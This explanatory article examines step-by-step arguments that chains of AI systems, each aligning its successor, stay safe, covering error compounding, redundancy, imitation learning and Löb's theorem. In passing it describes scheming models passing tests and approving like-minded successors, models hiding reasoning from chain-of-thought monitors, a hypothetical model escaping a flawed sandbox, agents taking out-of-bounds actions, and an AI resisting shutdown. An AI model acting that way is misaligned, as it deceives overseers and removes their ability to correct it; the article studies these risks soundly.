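# Step-by-step continuity arguments in AI alignment

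## What a step-by-step safety argument says

A step-by-step argument in AI safety, also called a continuity argument, is an argument that a very capable AI system will be safe because it is the last in a chain of systems where the first is safe and each later one differs so little from the one before it that safety carries over. Such arguments appear mostly in work on alignment. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users intend, including where no one can check. People can more or less judge today's systems by reading their answers and testing what they build, but developers expect people to lose that ability as systems become more capable than people. Something else will then have to judge the systems, and the obvious candidate is another AI system that people already trust. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both rely on such chains in their published plans for this reason.

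Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes one such chain in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), his reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI. Developers start with AI agents that can carry out machine-learning research projects that take a human expert twelve months, and people confirm that these agents follow instructions. Next, the developers ask the agents to build a system that people can trust with harder, twenty-four-month projects. That system builds another, which can also take on leadership and diplomacy. After many rounds, the chain reaches systems whose work no person could check, but each system along the way has had to align only a slightly more capable successor.

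Clymer offers two ways for agents limited to twelve-month projects to judge one that does twenty-four-month projects. Many of the weaker agents can work together to score a single stronger one. Or they can collect hard forecasting questions from the historical record, look up what happened, and train the stronger agent on the questions without showing it the outcomes. The plan works only if building a trustworthy twenty-four-month system is itself a twelve-month project, because otherwise the first agents will not manage it.

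### The three parts

Number the systems in the chain 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n*, and let *S* be the property that matters, for instance "follows its developers' instructions". The argument then has this form:

- Base case: system 0 has *S*.
- Step condition: for every *k* below *n*, if system *k* has *S*, then system *k* + 1 has it too.
- Conclusion: system *n* has *S*.

Mathematicians use the same form in proofs by induction, which establish a statement for every whole number. They prove that the statement holds for the first number and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The inference is valid whatever *S* is, so a critic of a step-by-step argument has to dispute the base case or the step condition.

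A well-known false proof that all horses have the same colour shows how a single exception to the step condition can ruin the conclusion. The base case is that a single horse has the same colour as itself. For the step, if any *n* horses share a colour, then in a group of *n* + 1 the first *n* match and the last *n* match. These two sets overlap, so the whole group matches. This reasoning is sound for every *n* from 2 upward, but it fails in going from one horse to two, because the two sets have no horse in common. Testing the step at fifty larger values of *n* would reveal no error. A chain of AI systems could also break at just one link, perhaps at the first system that can build a stronger successor but cannot tell whether that successor is aligned.

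Unlike a mathematician, who proves the step for all numbers at once, AI developers can test only the links that already exist. They can be confident that the step condition holds, but not certain, and that confidence may decline over many links.

Alignment alone does not satisfy the step condition, so *S* has to be a broader property. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano defined alignment by motive, so that an aligned AI is one that tries to do what its operator wants. Such an AI can still misunderstand an instruction and, as he points out, can build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. *S* therefore has to include competence. The system must mean well, be able to tell whether its successor means well, and approve only a successor that also meets all these conditions. This broader property passes down the chain almost by definition, but it makes the base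 case much harder to prove, because developers would have to show that system 0 will judge well when it faces systems nobody has built yet.

For the same reason, some safety measures can't serve as the foundation for a chain. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a plan for "bootstrapping", in which aligned AI systems design the next ones and align them better than people would. The company's researchers both train models to be aligned and try to prevent severe harm from any model that is not. Only the training supports bootstrapping. Safeguards might keep a misaligned model harmless for now, but they give it no reason to do its best at aligning a successor, and people may be unable to spot sabotage in novel research.

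Another candidate for *S* is corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. A system could be aligned in some sense without being corrigible. For example, it might pursue its users' long-term interests as it understood them, and resist a shutdown that it thought would harm those interests. Corrigibility is attractive for a chain because people could repair a flaw later, provided they noticed it.

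### Evidence for the first link, and the gap to the next

In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI in effect made the base case its goal by aiming to build one sufficiently aligned system that could help solve all the other alignment problems. Clymer sets a fairly low standard for such a system. The first agents need to follow instructions reliably on research projects much like the ones they trained on. He does not require that they would behave well with unlimited power, a test he thinks most people would fail.

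Even that is hard to establish, since a weak system may behave well only because it lacks the means to do otherwise, or only in familiar conditions. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, treats distribution shift as the heart of the alignment problem. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. In Pachocki's example, an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people into giving them access, but took other actions that were out of bounds and went against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings.

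Scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate, is a worse possibility. A scheming system would pass the tests for the base case and could then approve a successor that shared its aims. Adrià Garriga-Alonso doubts that current models scheme. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), he considers the objection that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide a plot in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and that nobody has seen them plotting a takeover there. This argument is reasonable for the models of 2025, but it loses force for later models in the chain of successors. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is steadily less able to rely on reading chains of thought, because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and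 can do more without writing any of it down.

Evidence for the step condition concerns the capability gap between a system and its overseer, the person or AI system that judges whether it is safe. The gap is how much more capable the system is than its overseer. A chain splits the enormous gap between people and the final system into many small ones, but how small they are depends on whether they are measured as ratios or differences. If each of Clymer's systems handles projects twice as long as its predecessor's, the ratio between neighbours is always two, but the difference grows from twelve months to twenty-four and then to forty-eight. Researchers disagree about whether the ratio or the difference better reflects how difficult oversight is.

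### Three claims under one word

Defenders of the step condition often appeal to continuity, which can mean three separate claims: that progress has no sudden jumps in time, that successive systems differ only a little in capability, or that a small change in capability causes only a small change in safety.

The claim about time concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is fast but continuous, because people often confuse the two. A takeoff lasting a few months could still pass through every intermediate level of ability. Steady progress also does not guarantee that successive systems are alike. If a developer trained a new system only once every five years, each system would differ widely from the last, even if the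 field had progressed smoothly in between.

Google DeepMind's researchers base their version on an "approximate continuity assumption" that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. They explicitly do not assume that capabilities grow smoothly over time. If AI systems take over AI research, capabilities may jump from one month to the next, but the assumption still holds because research effort will have jumped too. It also allows some surprises if they are rare, limited to narrow skills and smaller than a single jump from complete inability to reliable performance.

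The points above concern capability, and safety can behave differently. A hypothetical developer releases a model every month, each scoring one point higher than the last on a hundred-point test of hacking skill. The models work inside a sealed computing environment with one flaw, which takes a score of 70 to exploit. Every model in the series has the same habit of using whatever route finishes its task fastest. The models that score from 60 to 69 stay inside the environment only because they can't exploit the flaw, and the model that scores 70 gets out. Progress was gradual and each model was almost the same as its predecessor, yet the first breach came with a single release. The base case was also false from the start, because the first model already had the habit, but ten months of tests gave no sign of it.

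Smooth growth in capability would still have helped, but only a developer who knew about the flaw. That developer would have seen the scores approaching 70 and had months to repair the environment. Google DeepMind's researchers mean to use their assumption this way, for instance by strengthening containment before models become able to break out of it.

Clymer does give a reason to expect safety to change gradually too. As the systems do more work, it becomes harder to evaluate, but they also put more labour into evaluating it, so no link in his chain contains an extreme distribution shift. One reader replied that different levels of capability bring different kinds of alignment problem. On this view, fixing a model's habit of inventing facts does little to help with the next problem, such as flattery. If that is right, more labour at each link will not be enough, since the overseer's experience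 may not apply to the new problem. Jan Kulveit, in *Continuity assumptions* (2022), grants that continuity in one dimension need not mean continuity in another, though he finds that the assumptions tend to go together.

### Four arguments that use the pattern

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, as a method for training an AI system on hard questions by combining answers to easier ones. If the easier answers are trustworthy and combining them preserves that trustworthiness, each round should produce a stronger system that is just as trustworthy.

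In a handoff, AI systems take over most of the work of aligning their successors, and the decisions that go with it. Pachocki describes an automated AI researcher as OpenAI's top priority. The company would work with it on alignment, though he also wants people to remain part of the process.

Slow-takeoff optimism is the hope that gradual progress will let people find and fix problems while the problems are still small. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says that if AI progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

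Gradual disempowerment is a process in which people lose influence over society's main systems bit by bit, without a sudden leap in AI or an openly hostile machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that existing trends and incentives could cause this process to end in an existential catastrophe.

Iterated amplification, handoff and slow-takeoff optimism all start from steps that look safe and infer a safe result. In the gradual disempowerment argument, Kulveit and his co-authors can grant that each step looks acceptable and still infer a disastrous result. These positions are logically compatible, because "acceptable" means acceptable compared with the previous arrangement. A company that gives one more decision to an AI system asks whether the change improves on last year's arrangement, and has no reason to ask how much influence people held at the start. A long series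 of such improvements can therefore lead to a situation that nobody would have agreed to.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

A proof can show that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but not that a trained neural network satisfies them. Pachocki thinks researchers have no satisfactory theory of how such networks generalise to new situations and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. This is a problem for handing research over to AI, because the theory that would justify doing so may have to come from the AI itself. For now, he considers the ability to test alignment techniques arguably more important than the techniques themselves.

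Argued proposals, such as Clymer's essay, identify what would have to be true for a chain of steps to hold. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), is most hopeful about AI systems doing research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods, and he would use plenty of it to help automate more conceptual research safely. Direct evidence will therefore be scarcest for the links that depend on conceptual research.

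Controlled experiments can measure how well oversight works at a given capability gap. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this in several games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed in a chain where each trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the next trusted model. For a total gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, at which the stronger player wins about ten games in eleven, the calculated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game and 9.4% in a war game. Games are crude stand-ins for alignment research, so the percentages themselves are weak evidence. The difference between them is more informative, because it means that a gap small enough for one kind of oversight can be far too large for another.

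Observing deployed systems provides evidence from conditions that no laboratory reproduces, but only about models that already exist. OpenAI calls what it has learned from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Human influence is a property of economies and governments, so tests of a model cannot measure it, and evidence about gradual disempowerment comes from studying societies instead. Developers increasingly write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Every system in a long chain could have a sound safety case while people's influence shrank from each system to the next.

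## When small errors stay small and when they grow

Each step in a chain of AI systems has a small chance of failing, or may turn out slightly worse than it should. How much we should trust the whole chain depends on how these chances and errors combine.

### Adding up the chances of failure

If each step preserves safety with probability 99.9% and the steps fail independently, the chance that all *n* steps preserve safety is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

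Independence is a strong assumption about systems that share designers, data and training methods. Even without it, the chance that at least one step fails is never greater than the sum of the steps' separate chances of failing. For 100 steps at 0.1% each, the sum is 10%, slightly more than the 9.5% that follows from independence. For 1,000 steps the sum is 100%, so the rule gives no information. The rule is most useful for deciding how much risk to allow at each step. A developer who will accept a 5% risk over 50 steps can allow each step 0.1%, without knowing how one failure affects another.

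It is hard to show that a step is that safe. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A chain of AI generations might have a few dozen steps, so its record would be too short to provide this evidence. The developer would have to test each kind of step many times or understand why it works.

Some chains have no planned end, because each system would build another. If the steps are independent and all have the same chance of failing, such a chain will eventually fail, however small that chance is. It can last forever only if the failure chances have a finite sum. Chances of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, halving each time, add up to 2%, so the chain has at least a 98% chance of never failing. If the chances shrink too slowly, the chain will still fail eventually. For example, chances of 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%,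 1/4% and so on have a sum that grows without limit, though a chain with these chances is 87% likely to survive its first million steps.

### When failures come together

If a developer knows only that each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if the steps all fail together or not at all, for example because they all rely on the same grading software, which has a 0.1% chance of being broken. It is 100% if exactly one step is sure to fail, as when a saboteur plans to strike once, at a random step. If the steps fail independently, it is about 63%.

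When every step has to hold, an unbroken chain is more likely if failures tend to cluster, for a given average failure rate. Uncertainty about how hard the problem is has the same effect. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the steps never fail and a 50% chance that each step fails 0.2% of the time. The average failure rate is 0.1%, but the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 57%, compared with 37% if each step were known to fail 0.1% of the time. The chance is higher because the failures are concentrated in the case where the problem is hard.

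A critic of a fifty-step plan might give each step a 95% chance of holding and multiply these to get 8% for the whole plan. Multiplying is correct only if each figure is the chance that a step holds given that all the earlier ones held. Forty-nine successes in a row would be good evidence that the fiftieth step will hold too, so the 8% is too low if the critic's 95% ignores that evidence.

Shared causes have the opposite effect on backups, where only one of several checks has to work. If two inspectors each miss 1% of unsafe systems and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one unsafe system in 10,000 on average. If they always miss the same systems, the second inspector adds nothing. Most plans for chains of AI systems have both structures, because every step must succeed and each step has several checks. Using similar models throughout could therefore make the steps succeed or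 fail together, while making the checks at each step much weaker than they look.

### Errors that shrink, add up or multiply

So far a step has either held or failed, but misalignment can also be a matter of degree. Let the deviation of a system be its distance from what its designers intended, on a scale where 0 is perfect. When one system produces the next, the successor inherits the existing deviation multiplied by some factor *L*, and the step adds a new error *e*:

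next deviation = L × present deviation + e

Starting from zero, the deviation is *e* after one step, *Le* + *e* after two, and *L*²*e* + *Le* + *e* after three. After *n* steps it is e(1 − Lⁿ)/(1 − L), or simply *ne* if *L* is exactly 1. With *e* = 0.01, the results are:

| *L* | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
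| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When *L* is below 1, each step corrects part of the error from earlier steps, and the deviation never exceeds *e*/(1 − *L*), which is 0.1 for *L* = 0.9. When *L* is 1, errors add up. When *L* is above 1, they compound because every later step enlarges them. The correction has to be fairly strong to help much over a chain of realistic length. With *L* = 0.99, the limit is 1, and after 50 steps the deviation is not far below what it would be without correction.

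The four chains are also hard to tell apart at first. After ten steps the largest deviation is only about two and a half times the smallest, and a noisy measurement could easily miss the difference. A good record over the first few generations is therefore weak evidence about *L*. A better test would be to introduce a known flaw into a system and measure whether its successor has more or less of it.

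*L* also determines how much the base case matters. An initial deviation of 0.1 contributes 0.0005 after 50 steps if *L* is 0.9, and 11.7 if *L* is 1.1. The argument that a roughly corrigible system would help people repair its remaining flaws amounts to a claim that *L* is below 1, at least for small deviations.

The table assumes that all the new errors push in the same direction. If their directions are random and *L* is 1, they partly cancel, and after 50 steps the typical deviation is about 0.07 instead of 0.5. Some errors in training are probably random in this way, but if human raters prefer flattering answers in every round, every round pushes the model towards flattery.

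### How many steps to take

Step-by-step plans assume that many small steps are safer than one large one. That depends on how the risk of a step changes with its size. Let *D* be the whole distance that the chain has to cover, for instance the capability gap between a system that people can judge and the final one, and cut it into *n* equal steps. Suppose each step fails with chance c(D/n)ᵃ + f. The first part depends on the size of the step, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly it falls as steps get smaller. The second part, *f*, is the same for every step, and covers things like a software bug in a new training run. Adding up the *n* steps gives:

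total risk ≈ cDᵃn¹⁻ᵃ + fn

If *a* = 2, *cD*² = 0.5 and *f* = 0.002, halving a step makes its size-dependent risk four times smaller, so taking twice as many steps halves that part of the total. The total risk is about 50% with one step, 6% with 16 steps and 20% with 100 steps, where nearly all of it comes from the fixed part. The best number of steps is the square root of *cD*²/*f*, which is about 16. If the developer cut the fixed risk per step to a quarter, the best number would double to about 32 and the total risk would halve to about 3%.

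With *a* = 1, halving a step only halves the size-dependent part of its risk, so that part of the total is the same for any number of steps. Each extra step also adds *f*, so one large step would be best if anyone could carry it out.

When *a* is below 1, a step's risk shrinks more slowly than its size, so dividing the distance into smaller steps raises the total risk even if *f* is zero. With *a* = ½, a size-dependent risk of 5% for one step becomes a total of 20% when the same distance is split into sixteen equal steps. Alignment would fit this case if every new training run had much the same chance of producing a scheming system, however little the run added to the system's abilities.

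A developer could estimate *a* by comparing two step sizes. If halving the gap between overseer and system cuts oversight failures to a quarter, *a* is about 2, and if it only halves them, *a* is about 1. Engels and colleagues measured oversight in games, and their results provide some evidence of this kind, though only for games.

The formula also assumes that the danger is spread evenly along the distance. In the earlier example of the sealed environment with one flaw, all the danger is at a score of 70, so smaller steps would not remove it.

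### Redundancy and shared errors

Repeating a step several times and taking a majority vote can make it more reliable. If three checkers are each wrong with chance *η* and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with chance 3*η*² − 2*η*³, or about 0.03% when *η* = 1%. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 1% of the time.

Real checkers are likely to be somewhere in between, where shared errors soon cause most of the majority's mistakes. If a tenth of each checker's errors come from a cause that affects all three, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time. With a hundred checkers, the majority would still be wrong at least 0.1% of the time, because voting can't remove errors that all the checkers share.

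The classic result on redundancy comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked whether a machine could work reliably if every part sometimes failed. In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), he built machines from "majority organs", which take three input signals and output the value that at least two of them carry. Each organ malfunctions with probability *ε*.

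If nothing is known about how the input errors are related, an organ's output may be wrong with probability up to *ε* + 3*η*. This is always more than *η*, so the guarantee gets worse with every operation, and a long computation becomes worthless. If the input errors are independent and the three inputs ought to agree, the probability of a wrong output is *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³), which can be smaller than *η*.

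Von Neumann then asked what happens when a machine repeats this many times. If *ε* is one sixth or more, the error rate moves towards 50%, and the output becomes unrelated to the right answer. If *ε* is below one sixth and the error rate starts below 50%, the error rate settles slightly above *ε*. For example, organs that fail 8% of the time give a final error rate of about 10%, however long the machine runs. The error rate can't fall below *ε*, because the last organ may itself malfunction.

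Turning this into a method for any machine was harder. Von Neumann's first construction works only if its organs fail less than 0.73% of the time, and a final error rate of 2% requires them to fail no more than 0.41% of the time. Each extra operation in the longest sequence also roughly triples the number of organs, so a sequence of ten needs about 59,000. He called the procedure impractical.

His alternative was to carry each signal on a large bundle of lines and follow each operation with a "restoring organ", which takes majority votes among the lines. If 20% of the lines are wrong, one round of voting reduces this to about 10%, a second to 3% and a third to 0.3%. Here *L* is below 1, but only while most lines are right. If more than half are wrong, repeated voting pushes the share of wrong lines toward 100%.

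The restoring organ also has to shuffle the lines. Each vote feeds its result into three new lines, which therefore share any mistake. If those three lines went into the same next vote, they would count as independent evidence even though they were not. Something similar could happen when several AI checkers are derived from the same model. Their agreement would be weak evidence unless developers worked to keep their errors independent, for instance by using different training data.

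*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves. Without checking, a model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of solving it. The system treated each move as a separate small task and collected answers until one was ahead by a set number of votes. It finished the puzzle without a mistake. A few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests that the models tended to make errors on the same moves. But their errors were independent enough for the right answer to win.

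This was a favourable test, because every position in the puzzle has one correct next move. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the result as an example of its theory, in which cross-checking can reduce the error of a long process almost to zero. But the theory covers sound checks and leaves out general debate between models, where messages can be persuasive and confident but wrong. Judging whether a successor is aligned is probably more like debate than like moving disks in the puzzle.

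### Copying an expert one action at a time

Some of the most detailed mathematics of compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. The steps are actions within a task rather than generations of AI systems, but the structure is similar because each action sets the conditions for the next.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of an expert and picks the wrong action 0.1% of the time in situations the expert meets. On a task of 100 actions, it has about a 10% chance of making a mistake. After that it may be in a situation that no recording covers, such as half off the road, and it could go wrong at every remaining action. If it does, it makes about 50 mistakes on average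 after the first, so the expected number over the whole task is about 5 (10% of 50). It would be 0.1 if one mistake never led to another. Their theorem gives an upper limit of *T*²*ε*, where *T* is the number of actions and *ε* is the error rate. The limit is 10 for this task and 40 for one twice as long.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, pointed out that errors do grow this fast on some problems, and proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner first trains on the expert's recordings. Then it performs the task while the expert gives the right action for each situation it gets into. The learner adds these answers to its training data, trains again, and repeats the process. It learns how to get back on the road because it has left it during training. The team tested DAgger on handwriting recognition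 and two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros., and it did better than earlier methods on both games.

With DAgger, the extra cost is at most about *uTε*, so it grows only in proportion to the length of the task, *T*. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It stays small if the expert can recover within a few actions. With *u* = 3, the limit for the driving example is 0.3, assuming the error rate is still 0.1% in the situations the learner creates. If a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit again grows with the square of the task's length.

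Both conditions have counterparts in a chain of AI systems. An overseer would need to judge each new system in the situations it creates, not only in those its predecessor met. People would also need to be able to undo mistakes, and corrigible systems would help with this. The first condition may be harder to meet, because DAgger assumes an expert who knows the right action wherever the learner ends up, and people can't play that role for systems whose work they don't understand. The method is still useful where a capable teacher exists. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that learn from a teacher model.

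Later work showed that a learner that copies an expert does not always make errors that grow with the square of the task's length. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra studied learners that train with the logarithmic loss, the standard training score for language models, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to what the expert did. The sum of this loss over a recording measures how well the learner predicts the whole recording, so the guarantee covers whole performances instead of single actions. They proved that the number of recordings a learner needs can be independent of the task's length, provided that the total reward has a fixed range, the learner uses the same learned rules throughout, and some setting of the model can reproduce the expert exactly. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner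 and expert did not grow with the length of the task.

The last of those requirements often isn't met. For example, a small model that learns from a large one can't reproduce everything its teacher does. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that in such cases the learner's error can again grow with the length of the text it writes, even if the learner could represent a good approximation. Improved training can keep the growth roughly proportional to length, but no method that just adds up a loss for each word or word fragment can do better. Other methods avoid the growth in principle but need an impractical amount of computation. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also suggest that a mismatch between learner and expert matters more than a shortage of recordings.

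When each model in a chain is larger than the last, a successor may well be able to reproduce its predecessor, but the predecessor will not be a perfect teacher. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who sometimes takes a random wrong action. If a learner has only recordings of the expert, the number it needs to match the expert without these slips may grow exponentially with the length of the task. If 1% of actions are slips, only about one in 23,000 recordings of 1,000 actions contains no slips. If the learner can instead ask the same imperfect expert about situations it has reached itself, the number of rounds it needs grows at most with the square of the length. In experiments on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, a method of this kind clearly beat copying when the teacher was noisy and did about as well when it was not.

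Copying can go much worse when actions are continuous quantities, such as the angle of a steering wheel, instead of choices from a list. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the learner's error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away if nobody acts. Their proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell from the experts' recordings which system it is in, and any simple, smooth rule that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them, in effect pushing *L* above 1.

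The exponential result does not cover every kind of learner. Simchowitz and his co-authors found that errors grew much less in their simulations if the learner committed to several actions at a time, and they proved that simple copying works when the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. The exponential result applies more directly to robots than to language models, because language models choose from a list of words and word fragments.

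All these theorems measure how closely a learner matches its expert. A successor that perfectly copied a misaligned predecessor would have zero error, so even the best of these guarantees doesn't establish whether the expert was worth copying.

### Why "about as safe as the last one" does not carry over

Developers often compare a new system with the one it replaces. This is practical because they know the old system well and can run the same tests on both. But a long chain of these comparisons can fail in the same way as an argument about heaps of grain, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* traces to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain to a collection that is not a heap does not make it a heap. It seems to follow that a million grains do not make a heap.

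This argument is an induction, with a base case and a step condition, and the trouble comes from the word "heap", which has no clear boundary. Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. Some think a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is, so one of the million steps is false. Others think truth comes in degrees and each step is slightly less than fully true. In Dorothy Edgington's version, degrees of truth behave much like probabilities, and the shortfalls can add up over a million steps just as small chances of failure do.

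According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Diana Raffman's explanation is that people confuse the step condition with a claim about pairs. The claim about pairs is that two neighbouring cases deserve the same verdict when someone considers them together. That is true, but the paradox needs a conclusion about a single case considered on its own. Similarly, two successive AI systems may be so similar that it would be unreasonable to release one and reject the other, but it does not follow that the fiftieth system is fit for release.

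Suppose a developer runs each new model through 1,000 safety scenarios and releases it if its score is no more than half a percentage point below its predecessor's. The first model behaves safely in 98% of the scenarios. If every release loses the full half point, the fortieth successor scores 78%, even though every model passed. Under a fixed requirement of 95%, the seventh successor would have failed with a score of 94.5%. The developer also could not reliably detect any one of these losses, because with 1,000 scenarios for each model, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two scores by about 0.7 points.

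Edgington's everyday examples work the same way. One more chocolate makes no difference that a dieter cares about, and putting off an unwelcome task by one day never matters. The dieter can keep the chocolates from adding up by setting a weekly limit instead of deciding about each one separately.

*SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, measures how far each version has moved from the original model instead of from the version just before it. Many small changes in the same direction then show up as one large change. A limit on this distance holds for any number of steps, whereas a limit on the size of each step lets the distance grow as steps are added.

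Measuring from the original model has drawbacks too. It treats the original as the ideal, so it would preserve that model's flaws and count an improvement in values as drift. It also works less well as later models gain abilities the original lacked, because nobody knows how the original would have behaved with them.

A fixed test can also miss part of what matters. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) modelled a system that proposes updates to itself and an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each one after a limited test. They constructed a chain in which every accepted update raises the score on the limited test but lowers the true score. This could happen with AI agents if each version did better on a one-hour test but worse on projects that last for weeks. Comparing the last version with the first on the same test would only show a larger improvement.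 To catch the decline, the developer would need to add longer tests as the agents took on longer work, and run them on the older versions as well.

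## Proofs and thought experiments about agents that approve their successors

In most plans for a chain of AI systems, each system has to approve the next one, either by building it or by judging whether people can trust it. Logicians and philosophers have studied idealised versions of these chains, in which the agents reason without error. Even then, the chain can fail because an agent may be unable to approve a plainly safe successor, or because every agent may have a good reason to approve the next although the chain leads to an outcome the first agent wanted to avoid.

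### Löb's theorem

The first problem comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns a formal system *T*, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough to do arithmetic. Such a system can also express facts about its own proofs, because every proof can be coded as a number. Let □P stand for "*P* has a proof in *T*". Löb's theorem is then:

If *T* proves (□P → P), then *T* proves *P*.

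The formula □P → P means that if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. According to the theorem, *T* can prove this formula only for statements *P* that *T* proves anyway. If *P* is a conjecture that *T* can't settle, then *T* can't even prove that *P* would be true if *T* proved it.

The proof uses a self-referring sentence *S*, which logicians construct so that *T* proves *S* equivalent to "□S → P".

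1. Suppose *S* has a proof. *T* can verify that proof, so □S has a proof too. *S* and □S together give *P*, so *P* has a proof. *T* can follow this reasoning, and therefore proves □S → □P.
2. By assumption, *T* proves □P → P. Combining the two, *T* proves □S → P.
3. But □S → P is equivalent to *S*, so *T* has now proved *S*.
4. Since *S* has a proof, *T* proves □S, and step 2 then gives *P*.

If *P* is the statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that *T* is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

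### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Take an agent whose goal is that a reactor never melts down. It takes an action only if it has a proof in *T* that the action is safe for the reactor. Now it considers building a successor that is better at thinking of actions but follows the same rule. The argument for doing so looks simple:

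1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line is □P → P, which means that if *T* proves an action is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proved this line for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including unsafe ones such as switching off the cooling pumps. An agent with a sound proof system therefore can't prove the second line, so it can't approve the successor. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

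The agent could avoid the obstacle by working out each of the successor's future actions and proving them safe one at a time, but then it would gain little from building a successor that is better at choosing actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do. They named this requirement the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where most of this work began, describes this kind of reasoning as one part of keeping an "intelligence explosion" aligned with human interests.

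The obstacle arises even for modest changes to an agent. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing. One part of the agent, which isn't fully trusted, suggests actions and supplies a proof in *T* that each is at least as good as the default. Another part checks the proof, and if it fails, the agent takes the default action. A person who believes that the theorems of *T* are true can see that this agent never does worse in expectation than its default. The agent can't use the same argument to approve a new version of itself with a better suggester and the same checker, because *T* doesn't establish that its own theorems are true.

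People who already accept *T* could approve the whole family of agents at once, however many generations it had, provided that each agent kept the same design. The difficulty arises when the agents have to give that approval themselves, as they would in a chain that no longer relied on human judgement.

### A chain of trust that runs out

The obvious repair is to give the first agent a stronger proof system than its successor's. Let *T*₀ be standard set theory, which mathematicians generally take to be consistent. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus axioms stating that everything *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same axioms about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₇ can prove the second line of the argument above for a successor that uses *T*₆, so it can approve that successor.

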